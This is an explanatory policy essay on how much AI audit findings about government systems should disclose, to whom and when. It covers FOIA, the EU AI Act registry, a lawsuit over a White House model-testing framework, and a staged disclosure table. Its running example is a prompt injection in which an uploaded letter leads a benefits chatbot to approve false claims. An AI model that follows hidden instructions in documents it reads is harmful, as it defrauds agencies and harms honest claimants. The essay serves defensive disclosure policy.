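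Exemption 4 protects only information that the government obtained from someone outside it, so it generally doesn't cover the results of an agency's own tests of a vendor's product, unless they reveal something the vendor supplied in confidence. An agency may therefore find it easier to keep results from the public if it lets the vendor run the tests and hand over a confidential report.

FOIA also requires agencies to release whatever parts of a record they can reasonably separate from the secret ones. Since 2016, an agency must also foresee harm from disclosure before it can withhold information, unless a law prohibits disclosure. If the requester sues, the agency normally has to list each withheld record and justify withholding it. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) cites the two court cases behind this practice. The list is called a *Vaughn index*, after *Vaughn v. Rosen*.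 Under *Mead Data*, the agency should also describe how much of a document is secret and where the secret parts are.

Public auditors have a stricter duty. When they omit confidential or sensitive information from a report, the Yellow Book requires them to say so and explain why. They should also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper or illegal practices, and reword the report if so. Readers of an audit of the benefits chatbot would therefore know that the auditors had withheld a finding. The Yellow Book doesn't bind an agency that commissions its own tests, and people waiting for the CAMLIS report never got such a notice.

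People can't ask about a system they have never heard of, so the EU's AI Act requires providers to enter most high-risk systems in an EU database and public bodies to register their use of them. The public will be able to look up a benefits agency's fraud model, for example. But systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section, which only the European Commission and certain national supervisors can open. Even those entries omit the short description of the system's data and logic that public entries include. The gaming and security arguments can justify hiding how a visa model scores applicants, but they are much weaker grounds for hiding that the model exists, since applicants can't avoid it by knowing about it. The high-risk rules don't apply to these uses until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how well the supervisors will use their access.

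### The White House's testing framework

A lawsuit over the Trump administration's framework for testing new AI models shows how the American rules work in practice. The framework, which followed the June 2026 executive order, covers developers' models rather than agencies' own systems. But agencies buy those models, and anyone auditing a federal chatbot would want to know how the government tested the model it runs on.

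Protect Democracy, a non-profit that often challenges the administration in court, asked for the framework in August 2026 and sued on September 1. The group's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers get early access, without Congress or outside experts checking its choices. "Choosing" may be too strong, since the framework is officially voluntary.

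Two weeks later the group narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, the terms for taking part in the Gold Eagle vulnerability clearinghouse, the names of the "trusted partners" who get models before release, and the legal authority for both schemes. On October 30 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied for itself and three other bodies, withholding all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index.

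| Records | Pages | Exemptions | Best argument for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | It may reveal what the government tests for |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 | It includes legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | They would reveal developers' customers |

The decision to withhold the messages is the easiest to defend. The government argues that the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists, and a competitor would probably like to see those. Attackers could also learn from the names which organisations hold an unreleased model.

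The draft order is a harder case. Governments normally keep their lawyers' comments secret because lawyers give franker advice when they know it will stay private. But this draft was the only record the government offered on its legal authority. The government could name the law it relies on in one sentence without disclosing any advice, and that would answer Allen's claim that the scheme has no legal basis.

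The government claims that it can't release any part of the framework, which is the most important document. Its seven pages could contain technical thresholds that would help an adversary, but they presumably also contain ordinary rules, such as how a company applies to take part and how long a review lasts. The executive order already made the 30-day limit public. Exemption 5's protection for deliberations normally covers only material from before a decision, so it is a weak basis for withholding a framework that officials had reportedly described as complete. But the exemption also protects presidential communications, which can include final documents.

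Before the October letter, a White House spokesperson gave a weaker reason for the secrecy when the press asked about it. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the spokesperson as saying that the government was not going to "broadcast" information to everyone merely because it was unclassified. If the framework was unclassified, which the remark doesn't prove, an agency would still need a FOIA exemption to withhold it, and reluctance to broadcast information isn't an exemption.

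A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a more sympathetic explanation. He accepts that secret tests don't inspire confidence, since nobody approves medicines or cars that way. But he suspects that the government has little to hide yet, because the science of testing AI is so immature, and that the framework mainly gives it a head start on the offensive and defensive uses of new models. A government would want to keep that private. If he is right, the government may be keeping the tests secret partly to hide how thin they are, so avoiding embarrassment would again be a motive.

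The scheme does little to let independent readers check the withheld findings. When the order came out, Hickok noted that it gave the GAO no role and didn't require even an unclassified summary for Congress. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the withheld records by early November, so a judge may still read them and agree with the government.

### The Pentagon's test reports

The Pentagon's decision to put its weapons-testing reports behind a staff login meets some of these criteria. It applies to both favourable and unfavourable reports, and Congress still receives them. The department's fear that adversaries could use AI to piece the reports together is also plausible, because software now cheaply does work that once took a team of analysts.

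But the department removed whole reports, including old ones that any serious adversary could already have copied. It could have withheld less. In early 2022 the testing office issued its annual report in two versions, one for the public and a fuller one for officials. Critics complained that the public version hid too much, but the public could at least read something. If AI has made certain combinations of facts dangerous, the office could use the same software to find and remove them. The Defense Secretary had already cut most of the office's staff, so it is reasonable to suspect that he didn't mind losing the publicity too.

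### What secrecy costs other agencies

Suppose 40 agencies use the same language model to read documents from the public. Ten test whether it follows hidden instructions, and each test has a 40% chance of finding the attack that worked on the benefits agency. On average, four will find it. If all four keep quiet, the other 36 remain exposed, including six that tested and wrongly concluded they were safe. If one of the four warns the others, all 40 can add a second income check or switch off uploads.

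Governments can in principle warn one another privately without telling the public. Classification makes this difficult, because most staff in a benefits office have no security clearance and can't read a classified warning about their own chatbot. City and state governments have even less access to the information. Hickok similarly argues that many security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure won't learn what the government's tests found. As a civilian body, CAISI used to be able to share its results with the public and other researchers. When the White House halted its reports in June, analysts told the Hindustan Times that such sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control.

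Withholding the CAMLIS report hurt the tested companies' customers. Company representatives attended the exercise, so they probably learned a good deal about their products' weaknesses, but their customers did not. In September 2025, the GSA announced an arrangement to make Llama available across the federal government. An agency that wanted to use it to answer questions from Gujarati speakers would have had good reason to read what the testers had found in that language, even if Meta had updated the model since. Without the report, it would have had to commission its own test or hope that the vendor would mention the problem.

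Secrecy also weakens agencies' bargaining position with developers. If one agency complains about hidden instructions, the developer can treat it as a local problem with that agency's software. Forty agencies with the same evidence could refuse to renew their contracts until the developer improved the model, but they would first have to learn that they shared the problem.

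## How much should an audit report disclose, to whom and when?

An auditor who has confirmed the attack with the letter can release different parts of the finding to different people at different times. The finding has at least seven parts:

1. *A flaw exists.* The benefits chatbot has a serious security problem.
2. *Its type.* It is a prompt injection.
3. *The system affected.* The problem is in how the chatbot reads uploaded documents.
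4. *Its severity.* An attacker can get the agency to approve a false claim.
5. *The people harmed.* Suppose the agency has paid 12 false claims, and wrongly suspended 30 honest claimants while looking for them.
6. *How often the attack worked.* It succeeded in 30% of attempts.
7. *The steps to repeat it.* These include the wording of the letter.

Holding an agency accountable usually requires only the first six items. A legislator can use them to demand a second income check, and a suspended claimant can use them to appeal, without reading the letter. Most attackers would also need the seventh item, the letter itself, because they don't have one that works on this chatbot.

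Naming the type of flaw can also reveal how to exploit it, as with the empty box on the claim form. The lookup tool is nearly as bad, because anyone with an account who hears about the missing check can try a neighbour's claim number. In such cases the auditor should publish the other five parts but keep the type confidential until the flaw is repaired.

A report that leaves out the steps of an attack can still help attackers a little. Someone whose first letter fails, and who has read that the attack works 30% of the time, knows that four independent attempts have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Accountability also sometimes requires the steps. If an agency insists that an attack would never work in practice, as Georgia's officials did about their ballot-marking devices, someone independent has to repeat it.

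### Which readers need which parts?

In this table, day 0 is the day the auditor confirms the finding. "Supplier" covers the integrator and the model's developer, and "other operators" are agencies that use the same model or integrator.

| Part | Agency | Supplier | Other operators | Legislature | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 7 | Day 7 | Day 7 |
| Its type | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 7, with advice on mitigation | Day 7, in confidence | Day 7, or after the fix if the type gives away the method |
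| The system affected | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 7, naming the shared software | Day 7 | Day 7 for the service; after the fix or on day 90 for the faulty component |
| Its severity | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 7 | Day 7 | Day 7 |
| The people harmed | Day 0, with names | Numbers only | Numbers only, by day 90 | Numbers only, once counted | Numbers only, by day 90 |
| How often the attack worked | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 7 | Day 7, in confidence | After the fix or on day 90 |
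| The steps to repeat it | Day 0 | Day 0 | On request, through a coordinator | Restricted annex, open to a named expert | After retests show that the known operators are safe |

Several published proposals would give different readers different parts of an audit's findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes licensed private bodies that would check AI systems. The assessed company and the body that supervises the checkers would get the full report, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. When a finding involves both a developer and the organisation using its model, each would learn what concerns its own system but not the other's secrets. Policymakers would get combined, anonymous results from many assessments, and the public would get a structured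 statement of what the checkers examined, the overall result and its limits.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing leading AI developers, is similar but also recommends that the auditor attest to the fairness of the public summary. For other operators, Majumdar and colleagues suggest disclosure centres that send out reports by subject. An agency could subscribe to warnings about the model it uses, or about any flaw that affects cybersecurity.

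The seven parts, the dates and most of the cells combine these proposals with software practice in a new and untested way. The GAO made a similar division in its test of four chatbots. It named the products and the kinds of attack but did not disclose which product had produced which plan.

The public also needs to know about the audit itself. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends stating what access, time and money the auditors had, who chose them, and what any confidentiality agreement prevented them from reporting. Very little of this would help an attacker, so it can go into the first notice. Announcing only that an audit took place may be worse than publishing nothing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that people could take a company's participation in a review as evidence that its practices are adequate.

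### A worked example

Suppose there is a constant chance *r* each day that someone exploits an open flaw. The chance of at least one exploitation in *d* days is then 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵈ. The rates and repair times in this table are all assumptions, since nobody has measured them for a benefits chatbot. A *bare notice* gives the service's name and the flaw's severity but no technical details.

| Policy | Assumed daily chance | Assumed days until the flaw closes | Chance of exploitation | Assumption that drives the result |
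|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0.2% | 200 | 33% | The slow repair |
| 90-day deadline, met on time | 0.2% | 90 | 16.5% | The deadline speeds up the repair |
| Full details at once | 10% | 20 | 88% | Publication attracts many attackers |
| Bare notice at once | 1% | 3, because the agency switches uploads off | 3% | The quick switch-off |

Secrecy does badly in this example because the repair takes 200 days. If the agency fixed the flaw in 20 days without any publicity, the risk would be only 4%. The deadline halves the risk because we assumed that it more than halves the repair time. The research on patching makes it plausible that a deadline speeds up repairs, but not necessarily by that much. If full details were published, the agency would have to fix the flaw within three days for the risk to be lower than with 200 days of secrecy.

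The bare notice looks best mainly because the agency switches uploads off. If uploads stayed on for 90 days after the notice, the chance of exploitation would be 60%. If the agency switched them off in three days without telling anyone, the chance would be 0.6%. The notice therefore reduces the risk only if the agency wouldn't have acted without it, although it has other benefits, such as informing claimants.

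This is why the table of readers has a seven-day gap between the auditor's private warning to the agency and the release of the notice. Even if the agency ignores the warning and takes three days to switch uploads off after the notice appears, the total chance is only 4.3%.

For comparison, Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that the June 2026 directive gives federal agencies between 3 and 60 days, depending on the risk. The assumed 200-day repair is much slower, but an integrator may well need that long to rebuild a custom chatbot. The directive doesn't apply to contractors, though the law firm Wiley (2026) notes that CISA told agencies to review their contracts.

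#### When no fix exists

Suppose that on day 90 uploads are still on and nobody knows how to stop the attack. If the auditor publishes full details, the assumed 10% daily chance of exploitation compounds to 96% over the next 30 days. The chance is 26% if the auditor publishes only a bare notice and 6% if it continues to keep the flaw secret. If the agency switches uploads off, the chance is zero under all three policies.

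Publishing everything on day 90 therefore suits the lookup tool much better than the letter. For the letter, the report should disclose the consequences on day 90 but not the wording.

The example assumes that attacks arrive at a constant rate, though they probably peak soon after publication, and it treats one false claim the same as a thousand. It also leaves out that claimants may wait longer for money if uploads are switched off and they have to post their letters. If attackers are already using the flaw, the chance of exploitation is 100% whatever the auditor does, and the useful question is how to stop them quickly.

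### Deadlines that trigger publication

With an automatic deadline, a report is published unless someone with authority stops it, so officials can't block it by not answering emails. The CAMLIS report that The Decoder described had no such deadline, and nobody had to give a public reason for withholding it.

American agencies may ask outsiders who report vulnerabilities to delay disclosure only for a limited time. CISA (2019) summed up this rule as no "catch and keep" when it drafted its disclosure directive. The White House (2020) told agencies to set their own timeline for coordinated disclosure and to keep the people who report vulnerabilities informed. But these rules cover people who report through an agency's public disclosure policy. An auditor under contract may have given up the right to publish, so the auditor and the agency should agree on disclosure dates before testing starts,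 as *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends for AI red teams in general.

If auditors never publish the steps of an attack that still works, their deadline puts less pressure on the agency than Project Zero's does, so the pressure has to come from something else. The rules could require a named official to choose on day 90 between switching the function off and signing a public statement that accepts the risk of leaving it on. Few officials would want to sign such a statement about a chatbot that approves false claims, but those with a good reason to leave it on could explain why.

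Publishing figures that already exist would be an easier first step. CISA's directive requires agencies to report every quarter how many valid vulnerability reports have been open for more than 90 days and the median age of the open ones. Attackers would learn almost nothing useful from these numbers, but a legislator could use them to see which agencies are slow to resolve reports.

### Sealed evidence and retests

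The steps can stay in a restricted annex and be published later. On day 7 the auditor could publish a hash of the annex, which would include a long random number, so that readers can later check that nobody rewrote it. The annex would become public after retests showed that the known operators were safe. If that hadn't happened within a year, the agency would have to justify another year of secrecy.

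Attackers have reason to steal the annex, and Longpre and colleagues warn that collecting information about flaws in one place creates a target. The auditor should therefore store annexes from different audits separately and let the legislature's expert read them on the auditor's premises.

The public report should include retest results, with the numbers from both tests. "The agency has addressed the problem" is much less informative than "the attack worked in 90 of 300 attempts before the repair and 9 of 300 after it". The numbers also show that the attack still works sometimes, which is acceptable if the agency now checks incomes against its own records. Kalkar and colleagues also want unresolved issues to stay visible in the record.

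### Who decides when the agency and the auditor disagree?

The agency might argue that the words "prompt injection" in the day 7 notice reveal too much, while the auditor considers them harmless. AI developers and their outside evaluators have recently had similar disagreements.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that, as of October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Both companies had endorsed editorial independence weeks earlier. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports and only removed confidential information.

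In November, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, announced narrower terms for its work at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, but it can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

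The rule about unfavourable findings would work well for agencies too. The benefits agency could ask the auditor to leave out the name of a faulty component, but not the fact that 30 honest claimants lost their payments. Somebody still has to apply the rule, and each candidate has weaknesses:

- The *auditor* knows the evidence best and can decide fastest, but may gain attention from a dramatic report and won't bear the cost of an attack.
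- A *court* is independent of both sides and can enforce its decision. It can also be very slow, as the nearly two years of secrecy in Georgia showed.
- A *legislative committee* can question the agency's head in public and influence its budget. But its majority may want to protect the government, and its members may leak.
- An *independent panel* of specialists could understand the attack and decide within days. It would need members with no ties to the agency, the supplier or the auditor.

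Kalkar and three colleagues would send technical disputes to a panel that took no part in the original assessment and is paid from a separate fund. They adapted the idea from Britain's financial regulator, which can order an independent expert review of a firm. But they point out that qualified AI evaluators are scarce and overlap heavily with developers' staff and contractors. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may have a professional interest in more work for independent evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes sending disputes over redactions to arbitration or a standards body, and letting the assessed company correct factual errors and put its objections in the final record.

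Charnock and colleagues describe an escalation path for serious problems that a developer won't fix. Evaluators would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the company's board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. When the operator is a government agency, the last step could return the problem to the people who refused to fix it, so the path has to end with a legislature or a court.

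The following arrangement combines these ideas, though none of the proposals contains it in this form. The auditor decides on the first six parts after hearing the agency's objections. The agency can ask a panel to delay publication of the steps, or of a type of flaw that gives away the method, for 30 days at a time and for stated reasons. The legislative committee receives those reasons, and either side can go to court. If nobody rules before a deadline, the auditor publishes according to the table.

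An agency could also prevent an unwelcome finding by withholding the logs. Kalkar and colleagues propose making "insufficient evidence" a formal result, so that an organisation can't get a clean report by refusing to cooperate.

### Telling the people already harmed

The agency should write to the 30 suspended claimants as soon as uploads are off, without waiting for the public report, because they may be missing rent payments and they have only a few weeks to appeal. It should tell them what went wrong with their claims, what it is doing about it and how to get a review, but not how the attack worked. If a claimant's time to appeal has already run out, it should start again from the date of the letter.

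Claimants can show such letters to anyone, so sending them to thousands of people effectively makes their contents public. The agency should therefore block the attack before it sends the letters, and include only what it would tell a journalist.

Existing rules cover part of this. CISA requires agencies to assess whether a reported vulnerability has already had an impact and, where applicable, to treat any impact as a security incident or breach. EU data protection law requires an organisation to tell people without undue delay when a breach of their personal data is likely to put them at high risk. These rules would help a claimant whose record a stranger opened through the lookup tool. They are much less likely to help someone who didn't apply because the chatbot quoted last year's savings limit, since that error exposed no personal data.

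Honest people are in a similar position if the fraud model selected them partly because they filled in the optional box. The agency could tell them, without mentioning the box, that it had used an unreliable score and was reviewing their case.

Sometimes an agency can't identify the people it has harmed because its supplier holds the data. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its algorithm. The agency failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely data, which impeded later audits. A contract for a benefits chatbot should therefore guarantee the agency access to logs that link each decision to a claimant. Without such logs, the agency has to rely on a public notice, which some of the people harmed may not see.

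### Objections from agencies

Agencies may say they don't have the staff to meet deadlines. While CISA was preparing its directive, some industry and agency officials worried about a flood of reports, according to Nextgov's *CISA Finalized Directive on Vulnerability Disclosure Policies, Congressman Says* (2020). Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosure programmes, said in Duo's *CISA Issues Final Order on Federal Vulnerability Disclosure but Questions Remain* that the people and technology came "from a finite pool" and that the work could take resources from higher priorities.

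This is a good objection to a fixed deadline for repairs, but a weaker one to a deadline for publication. A notice takes little time to write, and an audit, unlike a public inbox, produces a limited number of findings that somebody has already checked. If an audit finds twenty serious flaws at once, the auditor could stagger the notices, starting with the most severe.

They may also object that attackers can learn where to look even from a bare notice. The worked example assumes that a notice makes exploitation five times as likely on any given day. If attackers with AI tools could find the flaw from the notice alone, the daily chance might be as high as with full details, and the risk over three days of exposure would be 27% instead of 3%. The agency can avoid nearly all of that risk by switching uploads off within its seven days. If it can't, because the function pays people's benefits,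 the panel should be able to delay the notice briefly.

A harder objection is that switching off a function certainly hurts honest people, to prevent a fraud that might never happen. If the letter attack is likely to produce a few false claims, but closing uploads would delay thousands of real ones, closing them is the wrong choice. The agency should then look for a milder mitigation, such as rechecking incomes. If it finds none, it may be right to leave uploads on, provided an official explains the decision publicly.

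### Objections from advocates of full disclosure

The people who can repair the benefits chatbot get the steps on day 0, and reading the letter would not help claimants protect themselves, although advocates of full disclosure argue that users need the method for that purpose. Advocates also argue that attackers may already have the method. If the agency finds that someone is already exploiting the flaw, it should publish the notice immediately but withhold the steps, because releasing them would still add more attackers. Withholding the steps does prevent outside researchers from checking the repair themselves until the annex comes out.

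They can also object that an agency and a friendly auditor could agree to call a disaster a minor problem, and nobody could prove otherwise without the evidence. The legislature's expert, the hash and the eventual release of the annex make such an agreement riskier. Uninvited researchers could also publish their own findings.

But these safeguards depend on a legislature, a court or a panel that is willing to contradict the government. Where none is willing, a restricted annex mostly serves to hide findings, and an auditor who warned the agency privately and then published everything might do less harm than one who followed the table.
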